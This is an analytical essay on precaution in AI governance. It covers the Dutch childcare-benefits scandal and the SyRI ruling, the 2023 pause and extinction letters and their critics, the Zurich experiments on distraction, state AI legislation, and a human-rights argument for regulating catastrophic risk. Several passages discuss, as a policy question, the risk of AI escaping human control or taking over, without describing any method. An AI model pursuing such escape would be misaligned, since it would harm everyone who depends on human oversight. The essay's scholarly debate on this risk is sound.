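| Late 2014 | Tax officials propose reclaiming only the parent's unpaid share | Social affairs officials do not want to change the rules |
| 2016–2017 | Four advisory bodies warn that the benefits system can quickly cause serious debt | The policy continues |
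| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman criticises the treatment of 232 families | Ministers treat it as an isolated case until 2019 |

These warnings were about repayment and debt, not the model, and some of them came before the model existed. By August 2013 officials had described the harm to a minister, so there was little left for precaution to anticipate. But enforcing the existing rules would not have been enough either, because the courts were upholding the policy. The inquiry blames the courts for neglecting general principles of good administration, and parliament for passing a law without a hardship clause. The families needed a change in the rules, which came in December 2019.

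The argument for enforcement is much stronger for the citizenship indicator, but no one can enforce the law against a violation they don't know about. The tax authority began using the model in 2013, and the regulator did not publicly confirm that the model used nationality until July 2020. The regulator also complained that the tax authority had repeatedly misled it. A precautionary duty to publish the indicators before using them would have made ordinary law easier to enforce, because outsiders could have spotted this one by reading the list.

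Much would depend on who checked the evidence. An authority that kept data it should have erased might well have approved its own model, so an outside reviewer would have been a better safeguard. The American rule on children and pesticides is similarly weakened when regulators accept poor data from manufacturers. Some of the evidence could come from a pilot. By late 2024 the benefits office was running one for a new rent benefit model, and planned to use the results to complete its human rights and privacy assessments before using the model regularly.

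Such delays can let more fraud through. The benefits office argues that it cannot check every claim by hand, and in 2013 the public learned that a Bulgarian gang had collected benefits using false addresses. But some extra fraud during a pilot would hurt taxpayers less than a false accusation would hurt a poor family.

### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch court stopped SyRI, another welfare-fraud system, without waiting for proof that it had harmed a particular person. SyRI combined many kinds of personal data to predict who was likely to commit tax or benefit fraud, and the authorities used it only in what they considered "problem neighbourhoods". In 2019 the United Nations' expert on extreme poverty submitted a brief to the court warning of the risks to human rights.

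On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life. It found the system too opaque for people to check how it worked, and held that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. The claimants did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone.

The court was enforcing existing human rights law, but its judgment also worked as a precaution. Campaigners could challenge SyRI partly because it was based on published legislation, whereas parents didn't know that the childcare model existed. A similar ruling against that model would have ended a discriminatory way of choosing whom to check. It would not have helped the families whom officials picked out by other means, because they faced the same demands for full repayment.

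## The 2023 letters on pausing AI and on extinction, and their critics

Unlike the Dutch court ruling on SyRI, which stopped a system already in use, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked AI developers to stop before they built the systems that worried its signatories. Thousands of people signed it in March 2023. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a shorter warning about human extinction, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Critics answered both within days, mostly by pointing to people whom AI was already harming.

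### What the signatories asked for

The pause letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Other AI development could continue. The letter also called for new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the businessman Elon Musk.

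The letter is strictly precautionary. It says developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, and that larger possible effects require more confidence. The burden of proof therefore falls on the developer, as in the Wingspread Statement. But the letter uses two standards of proof. The main text says the protocols should make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote cites as a precedent the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". A family car meets the weaker OECD standard because people accept a small risk of a fatal crash, but no manufacturer could prove beyond reasonable doubt that nobody will die in it.

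Many signatories of the pause letter wanted less than its wording implies. *Why They're Worried* (2023), based on interviews with some of the earliest signatories, found that almost none had much hope of a six-month pause and that a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario in the letter. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) acknowledged that signatories did not all fully agree with the text and that some early names were false. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many experts feared extinction.

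On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. More than 350 others had signed by the day of its release, according to Goudarzi (2023). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader of Meta had signed.

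The statement names a harm but lacks the other two parts of a precautionary principle, a standard of evidence and a remedy. A government that endorsed it could ban the training of new models or hire one more researcher. Its stated purpose was to open up discussion and publicize how many experts took the danger seriously, so it works mainly as expert testimony. The press release adds that it is "crucial" to address the harms people already feel, but gives no guidance on dividing effort between those harms and the risk of extinction.

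### The critics' replies

The first research the pause letter cites in support is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". A reply by the same authors, published three days after the letter by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023), argued that the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from the companies that built them. The reply blamed longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. It also objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

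"None" is too strong, since the pause letter's proposals for watermarks and liability would help some of today's victims, and its critics welcomed the one for watermarks. But the letter does not mention the workers who filter disturbing material out of AI systems, or the artists whose work companies took for training.

Despite the tone of the exchange, both sides want companies to bear the burden of making their systems safe, and neither wants unelected technology leaders to decide how AI is developed. They disagree about who should decide instead. The pause letter gives independent experts a large part in writing and auditing the rules. The "Stochastic Parrots" reply argues that academics often depend on the technology industry for money, and that the people AI affects most, such as gig workers and migrants under automated border surveillance, should have a say. It also calls for companies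 to disclose their training data and model designs. A similar duty on the tax authority would have helped the Dutch parents.

Other critics wanted people to stop discussing extinction altogether. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to concentrate on today's problems instead of science fiction. In June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editorial objected that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race one another, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also objected that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

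A more moderate reply came from a philosopher and two computer scientists on the website fast.ai. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accept the precautionary principle and want "concrete steps" against risks that have not yet materialised. But they object to ranking extinction from AI as a global priority, because such a priority should be urgent as well as important. They suspect that most signatories believed runaway AI was still some way off and would require an unpredictable scientific advance. AI was already causing concentrated harm, which governments could reduce without waiting for that advance. The three writers would start with existing systems and their immediate successors, build institutions that could also deal with later dangers, and give more power to groups missing from the list of signatories. They also ask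 whether a democratic majority anywhere wants such powerful systems.

This is a good argument for starting with present harms, but it treats a distant danger as less urgent than a near one. Suppose a town expects a great flood in twelve years and needs ten years to build a dam. Its leaking roofs are doing damage now, but it must start the dam within two years. Whether AI catastrophe resembles the flood depends on how far off it is and how long protection takes to build. The judgement that runaway AI was a long way off dates from 2023, and the ranking would have to change if the danger came closer.

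Lazar and colleagues expect that a "rogue human" using AI could cause any given harm much sooner than a rogue AI could. Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument that work on AI takeover needs few resources of its own, because catastrophe requires human recklessness or malice, which society has other reasons to restrain. They answer that regulators may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which human failings matter most. For example, several researchers could each act sensibly, and others could still combine their results into something dangerous.

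### The distraction argument

The distraction argument is the claim that concern about AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms. To reach the conclusion that people should talk less about catastrophe, it needs other premises, which critics often leave unstated:

1. The attention and resources available for governing AI are limited.
2. Talk of catastrophe takes some of them away from present harms.
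3. Present harms have the stronger claim to them.
4. Talk of catastrophe should therefore recede.

It is an empirical question whether resources are limited and whether talk of catastrophe diverts them, but a moral one whether present harms have the stronger claim, though that answer also depends partly on how probable a catastrophe is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper, notes that doubts about that probability make other causes relatively more attractive, including poverty, global health and climate change. People harmed by AI would therefore not be the only ones with a claim on effort moved away from preventing catastrophe.

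Public attention to AI can grow, even if a regulator's staff may be fixed. Suppose that newspapers publish 60 articles a month on present harms and 40 on other AI topics. After a warning about extinction, they publish 300 a month, including 100 on present harms. The share of coverage given to present harms falls from 60 per cent to a third, but the number of articles about them rises by 40. To call the warning a distraction, a critic would have to show that newspapers would have published more than 100 articles on present harms without it.

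Swoboda and colleagues test the diversion claim in more detail. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would harm work on present problems.

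Swoboda and colleagues find little support for most of these links. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that than fear of extinction. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. They also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that ethics organisations were still receiving funding.

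This evidence makes a large diversion less likely but cannot rule one out. ChatGPT increased interest in all AI topics, so attention to present harms could have grown, but by less than it would have without the warnings. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which issued the pause letter. The paper does concede that some distraction is possible and that trade-offs exist, since removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing to reduce existential risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the distraction claim as contested because survey evidence counts against it for individuals but doesn't settle whether it holds for funding and institutional agendas.

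Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction ends with the conclusion that talk of existential risk distracts. Concluding that such talk should recede requires further argument, even if present harms have the stronger claim to attention. Heart attacks have a stronger claim on a hospital than broken wrists, but the hospital still sets wrists, because after a certain point another doctor on the cardiac ward adds very little. A stronger claim therefore justifies a larger share of attention, but not necessarily all of it. The conclusion that such talk should recede also depends on the attention saved going to present harms. If newspapers replaced stories about extinction with stories about product launches, the people AI harms would be no better off.

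### How improbable a disaster must be

Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who signed the pause letter and co-founded a research centre on existential risk, replied to the *Nature* editorial. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) defends the rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The reasoning resembles an expected-value calculation, in which a loss a thousand times larger deserves the same concern at a thousandth of the probability.

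The rule reflects how much harm each of the two possible errors would do. Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room admits many people who turn out to be healthy, because sending away one heart attack patient is so much worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. On Price's view, wrongly dismissing an existential risk would be so harmful that whoever wants to set it aside needs a far stronger case than whoever raises it. He points out that *Nature*'s editors had no body of expertise that could justify the confidence needed to dismiss it.

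His main illustration is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed to keep catastrophic failures to no more than one in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Since AI might endanger eight billion people, Price suggests a standard closer to that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. He calls this a very crude upper limit, and it is hard to apply. Airlines make so many flights that serious accidents still happen every year, even at that rate. If the limit for AI applied to each new model, the total risk would grow with every release, so a regulator would need to know whether the limit covered one model, one year or the whole future of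 the technology.

Price considers two objections. The first is that the *Challenger* engineers had objective probabilities and AI researchers do not. He answers that this is a difference of degree, because the engineers had no large trials either, and risk managers routinely rely on rough expert judgement. The second is that someone could use the rule to forbid almost anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price concedes that the worry is reasonable and relies on experts to exclude the fanciful cases. He adds that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny.

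That makes the rule dependent on expert opinion, and Price acknowledges that major figures in AI stand on both sides. Their disagreement is not a reason to ignore the danger, because his rule allows us to dismiss it only if we are nearly certain it isn't real. This is a sound answer to anyone who wants no work on catastrophe, but it does not settle how much work there should be. Suppose a regulator has 20 inspectors, and two of them can run every useful test researchers have devised for loss of control. A third would achieve little there, while one more inspector checking welfare software might prevent hundreds of false accusations. If the tests were harder to run, the extra inspector might do more good working on them. Price accepts that finite time and money force choices, and he recommends a joined-up approach to avoid inefficient specialisation, but he proposes no way to calculate how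 much should go to each kind of work.

The same reasoning about errors can support justice-centred precaution. A false accusation of fraud does more damage to a poor family than to a richer one, so less evidence of a fault should be enough to suspend a model that scores poor families. Price's rule concerns the size of a disaster and not who bears it, so it cannot settle how to compare ruin for a few thousand people with a small chance of death for everyone.

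### Whether the warnings serve those who issue them

Some critics questioned the motives behind the letters. On the day the extinction statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times used a headline in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) to ask whether the statement was a marketing ploy. Lazar and colleagues object that industry leaders were proposing rules for future AI that would strengthen their own position. They argue that people who profit from a danger should not be trusted to control it.

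Critics suspected self-interest behind both letters, but of different kinds. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, on spinellis.gr, argues that a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI while its competitors caught up. Some signatories worked for those competitors, including Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the pause letter's priorities benefited supporters of the institute behind it. The Musk Foundation was one of the institute's major donors. The heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement, and critics suspected that they wanted to impress investors or keep rivals out.

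Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies would choose such a strategy. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and a company that frightens politicians invites regulation. But a large company might welcome rules that smaller ones could not afford, as some firms did with precautionary testing requirements. Either way, academics with no company to protect also signed both texts.

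Showing that someone has a motive for making a claim does not refute it. If a seller of fire alarms warns that a building's wiring is dangerous, the owner should have the wiring checked, whatever the seller hopes to earn. The motive matters more when the owner can't check. The extinction statement offers no evidence except the standing of its signatories, so their interests bear on how much it should persuade anyone. Price accepts this in principle, since he wants decision-makers to disregard attacks on motive unless they affect the credibility of the advice.

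Interests matter most for the question of who should decide. A city should not let a seller of fire alarms write its fire code, however honest he is, because he would gain from requiring more alarms. Similarly, a company's warning can be a reason for government to investigate, but not a reason to let the company choose which dangers come first. Campaigners and researchers on both sides also compete for funds and attention, which is a reason for a public body to set the priorities. Public opinion cannot simply replace that body's judgment. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites a survey of 2,407 paid online respondents in the United States in which 59 per cent supported the letters, but people can support a warning without ranking it above other problems.

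### The critics' case in 2025

By 2025 some critics had moved from the wording of the letters to the institutions and methods behind them. In September, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, set out its position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but reject artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with human-like abilities across most tasks, as the sole focus of policy. They argue that treating its arrival as inevitable presents a political choice as a fixed fact, because the debate is then about how to control such systems and governments never ask whether anyone should build them.

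Their main criticism is that multiplying even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people gives a result that outweighs any present harm. That result looks precise, but the probability comes from experts' personal judgements about an unprecedented event. The method also allows a large enough benefit elsewhere to outweigh any violation of rights. Loi and colleagues conclude that long-term and present concerns will remain at odds as long as advocates of long-term concerns use a method that automatically overrides all others.

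The objection is strong against calculations that rely on vast future populations, but the case for precaution doesn't depend on such calculations. A 1 per cent chance of killing the eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Loi and colleagues can still object that nobody knows whether 1 per cent is the right figure, and that a government must not violate one person's rights to reduce a risk to others. Neither objection shows that the risk is small enough to ignore.

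AlgorithmWatch's position paper also reports that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. The paper's notes trace this figure to a 2023 post on an internet forum. The figure suggests that AI safety research is well funded, but without a figure for spending on present harms, or evidence that the money would otherwise have gone there, it does not show that safety research took funds from that work. The paper also describes a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy who joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is evidence of access, but the paper does not identify a measure on present harms that failed because of it.

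Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, criticise both camps. They compare three texts: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction, one from the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to accelerate, and one from DAIR. They conclude that all three present the future as fixed unless society adopts their remedy. This seems unfair to DAIR. Its reply to the pause letter describes the race for larger models as a set of business decisions that regulation can change. A warning that injustice will continue unless people act also leaves the outcome open.

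Oldenburg and Papyshev propose instead to test policies in pilots, record the harms AI causes and revise the rules as evidence comes in. They also want better ways for people to complain and obtain redress, which would have helped the Dutch parents, since only a small number of AI incidents lead to compensation. They would still treat catastrophes as hypotheses to test and debate, but not as the main basis for policy. They compare this approach with nuclear safety, where American regulators revised their rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They recognise that the comparison is difficult because people who fear losing control of AI expect no second chance. Their approach therefore works best for harms that society can survive and correct.

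They also acknowledge that they do not know how such stories reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or some other route. Their study compares three texts, so it cannot show that warnings of catastrophe have moved money or staff away from work on present harms.

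## The Zurich experiments on whether extinction warnings distract

The distraction argument depends on the factual premise that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from present harms. In 2024 Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, tested one version of this premise by showing news headlines to people in the United States and Britain and then asking them to rate the risks and benefits of AI (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Headlines about extinction made people take existential risk more seriously, but did not consistently make them take immediate harms less seriously.

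### Five headlines and three ratings

The three experiments had 10,800 participants, all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, putting them on record before collecting the data. This makes it harder to report only the convenient results.

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential threats from AI. Another read about immediate risks, and a third about benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not tone.

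In Study 1, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how much it would matter. In Study 2, in May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons separately how likely the outcome was within ten years ("likelihood") and how significant it would be if it happened ("impact"). In Study 3, in June, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

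### What the headlines changed

In Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd, since existential harms include human extinction, and it suggests that the impact question is a crude measure of how bad people think an outcome would be.

The table gives the effect of the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. An adjusted p-value measures how easily chance alone could produce such a result, after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually call a result "significant" if this value is below 0.05. Without the correction, testing 69 hypotheses would produce three or four "significant" results on average, even if the headlines had no effect.

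| Rating | Scale | Study | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
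| Likelihood, immediate risks | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are positive, which is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. But only one of the six is statistically significant after the correction, and four of the seven come from the same participants in Study 3. The results are therefore only weak evidence that extinction warnings make people more concerned about present harms.

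The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, which fell by 0.42, equivalent to 42 out of every 100 readers lowering their rating by one point. The fall is also larger than the 0.31 points that the headlines added to existential risk on the ten-point capability scale. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold, but is hardly weaker evidence than 0.049 would be. If the experiments had stopped there, critics of the extinction warnings could reasonably have cited them in support.

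Study 3 tested the same question with more people and did not find the fall. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. This is evidence against a fall as large as the one in Study 2, but a small fall is still possible. The two studies also differed in ways that might matter. Participants in Study 2, half of whom were British, each rated only one statement about immediate risks, while those in Study 3 rated all of them.

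The body of the article reports no consistent evidence of distraction, a more cautious conclusion than its title suggests. In a press release from the University of Zurich, Hoes likewise said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and cites the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

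### From one reading to years of coverage

Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away. Years of coverage might affect people differently. Repeated warnings could gradually change which dangers people think of first, or people could get used to the warnings and stop reacting.

A newspaper has limited space, so an article about extinction may replace one about biased hiring software. If the hiring article would have made a reader more concerned about bias, she loses that effect even if the extinction article does nothing to reduce her concern. To measure this loss, researchers would have to compare the group that read existential headlines with the group that read about immediate risks, rather than with people who read nothing.

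Rating risks also doesn't require participants to choose between them. Someone could rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten and still write only about extinction if they had an hour to write to a politician.

Later surveys do not repeat the experiment, but some cover longer exposure to extinction warnings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and discussion at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Afterwards, 96 per cent of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. An evening's discussion can change views considerably, at least among those who choose to attend. But the main results concern only existential risk, so they do not show whether the audience became less concerned about present harms.

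American polls from September 2026 suggest that people hold several worries at once. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival, but Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults, found the same ordering and wide concern about jobs. Worry about misuse differs slightly from worry about present harm, because misuse can include a future attack with an AI-designed weapon.

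YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while among conservatives it barely moved, from 45 to 44 per cent. This allows a rough test of whether fear of extinction displaces other worries. If it does, liberals should have become less concerned than conservatives about bias, surveillance and job losses. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats consider the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. But that question combines all the risks, and the test would need separate answers on each.

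### Newspapers and legislatures

Warnings of extinction might affect more than public concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. That could happen even if public concern stayed the same.

Newspapers help to set these agendas. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) collected opinion articles published in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023, 74 of which were really about AI. Short-term risk was a core argument in 31 of them and long-term or existential risk in 11, while the other 32 contained no argument about risk. Articles on both kinds of risk became more common after ChatGPT was released, but those on short-term risk increased more. Politicians and non-governmental organisations wrote none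 of the 11 articles on long-term risk.

One of the researchers had co-written an article in the sample, whose title means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", and she left a colleague to code it. The counts don't support the title's claim, at least for Swedish opinion pages, though news reports may differ. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines to support their remark that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes.

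Reports by American state governments also pay little attention to loss of control. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports from 18 state committees on AI. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 61 per cent of the reports, but none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. The committees discussed the benefits of AI in more depth than its risks, and 11 of the 18 gave economic growth as a motive for their work. If anything drew these committees away from present harms, it was more likely the hope of growth than fear of extinction.

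State laws show a similar imbalance. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the tracking service MultiState.ai, counts 144 new state laws on AI in 2025. Of these, 67 dealt with deepfakes and two with the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) classified 210 bills that affected industry. In its breakdown by topic, frontier models made up 2.9 per cent and other AI safety measures 5.4 per cent, compared with 11.7 per cent for high-risk automated decisions and 9.6 per cent for employment.

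Such counts measure legislative effort poorly, because a short ban on one kind of deepfake counts as much as a law that took a year to negotiate. They also obscure a contrast that supports the distraction argument. California and New York both enacted frontier safety laws in 2025, while several broad bills against discrimination by automated systems did not become law. Virginia's governor vetoed one, and Gluck and colleagues list others in California, Connecticut and New York that had passed at least one chamber by the autumn.

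This contrast doesn't show that one kind of law displaced the other. Virginia enacted no frontier safety law in 2025, so the veto there needs another explanation. California and New York are better places to look, because the same legislators were considering both kinds of bill. Committee calendars, amendments and interviews with staff might indicate whether anyone gave up a discrimination bill to make time for a frontier one. The frontier bills may also have succeeded because they applied to a few large developers, while rules on automated decisions would have affected thousands of employers, landlords and banks.

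States continued to legislate on both catastrophic risk and present harms in 2026. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists six more states where legislators introduced bills on catastrophic risk from AI models. One of them, Illinois, became the third state to enact a frontier safety law, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) from Engine, which represents start-ups. Engine also counts close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, at least a dozen of which became law. Many of those bills aimed to protect children, so legislators evidently still had time to address a present harm once it had caught the public's attention.

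Federal opposition may have limited state legislation more than competition between the two causes did. In December 2025 President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome". Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026) suggests that federal efforts to override state laws may have reduced the number of states that regulate AI, although 29 had enacted AI laws by mid-year. Federal pressure can block a law against biased hiring systems as easily as one on catastrophic risk.

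### Money and staff

The evidence on funding is weaker. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, citing a 2024 press report, states that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on existential risk from AI. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on current harms, but did not specify over what period. The two sums are not annual budgets, neither covers all the funding in its field, and the donors to one cause might never have given to the other.

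The grants to AI ethics organisations that Swoboda and colleagues cite are weak evidence against diversion. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so money that arrived in the autumn of 2023 may reflect priorities set before the extinction warnings. Better evidence would come from foundations that fund work on both catastrophic risk and present harms. If a foundation's total budget stayed the same while its grants for catastrophic risk grew and its grants for present harms shrank, that would be diversion. If both grew, or if the new money came from programmes outside AI, the distraction argument would be weaker.

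A trade-off seems most likely in staffing, because public bodies often take on new duties without new money. Suppose a regulator has 40 people checking welfare and hiring systems, and the legislature tells it to review frontier developers' safety reports as well, which needs ten people. If the legislature pays for ten new posts, the existing work loses no one, but if the regulator has to reassign ten inspectors, it loses a quarter of the staff protecting people from present harm. Public concern about biased hiring might be the same in both cases, so a survey could not show which had happened.

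The experiments tested the second premise of the distraction argument, that talk of catastrophe takes attention from present harms, but only in individual readers shortly after they saw a few headlines. Counts from newspapers and legislatures make a large diversion look unlikely, but they lack a comparison that could rule it out. The first premise, that resources are limited, is close to certain for regulators' staff in the short run, but whether catastrophe work takes people away from present harms depends on how governments pay for it. The experiments did not test the third premise, that present harms have the stronger claim. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated existential risk as less likely than immediate harm, but their ratings are evidence of what the public believes, not of how likely a catastrophe is.

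## The legal argument that states must guard against the worst case

Three law professors in Hong Kong, Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states have a legal duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about whether the risk is real. On this view, a government that ignores the risk is breaking the law, even if its other priorities are sensible.

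### From precaution to the right to life

The argument starts from the claim that the precautionary principle is now a general principle of international law that reaches beyond the environment. Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, a world trade agreement that lets states adopt provisional health measures when the science is incomplete, and a European Union court that applied precaution to consumer safety. But in their footnotes they also cite authorities who disagree, including Trouwborst, who found that the general principle covered only the environment. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described only "a trend" towards making it customary law.

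Even if the principle applies to AI, it might permit states to act without requiring them to. Permission would still be useful. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists, so a state that restricted dangerous AI products would have some defence against a trade complaint. To argue that states have a duty to act, Druzin and colleagues rely mainly on the 2011 opinion on deep-seabed mining, which treated precaution as part of a state's duty of care wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". They would also like developers to have to prove safety, as the Wingspread Statement would require, but concede that this reading of the principle lacks enough international support.

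The argument then turns to human rights law, which, unlike the precautionary principle, has tribunals and monitoring bodies that already hear complaints. This is attractive because diplomacy is moving slowly, and a lawsuit doesn't have to wait for rival governments to agree. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing diplomatic processes as fragmented and held back by geopolitical competition and low trust.

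The right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds states, not companies, but it also obliges states to protect people from threats that others create. Druzin and colleagues apply this duty to threats from AI developers. In 2019 the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, explained that states must guard against "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life, even if nobody dies. The threat need not be imminent. In a case against Australia, the committee considered a danger from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states must regulate dangerous activities, such as operating a waste site or a reservoir near homes. The rules must cover licensing, operation, security and supervision, although each state may choose the means. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states owe the same protection against AI, including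 to people abroad who might be endangered by a system developed within the state's borders.

This last step is an analogy, and a court could reject it. The committee explicitly endorsed precaution only for environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development. Reservoirs have burst before, so engineers know how it happens, but nobody has seen an AI system escape human control and kill people on a large scale. Uuk and colleagues graded loss of control "weakly plausible". A court might accept that grade as a plausible indication of risk but still hesitate to call extinction reasonably foreseeable. Druzin and colleagues respond by quoting Vanuatu's ambassador, who told climate negotiators in 1991, on behalf of small island states: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." They argue that waiting for better evidence could defeat the purpose of the right.

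If a court accepted every step of this argument, the right to life would protect people from extinction as well as the threats it already covers. The committee's list of threats that require state action includes traffic accidents, life-threatening diseases, widespread hunger, extreme poverty and homelessness. A government that moved money from food aid to AI safety might therefore meet one duty under the right to life by neglecting another, and Druzin and colleagues propose no rule for ranking these duties.

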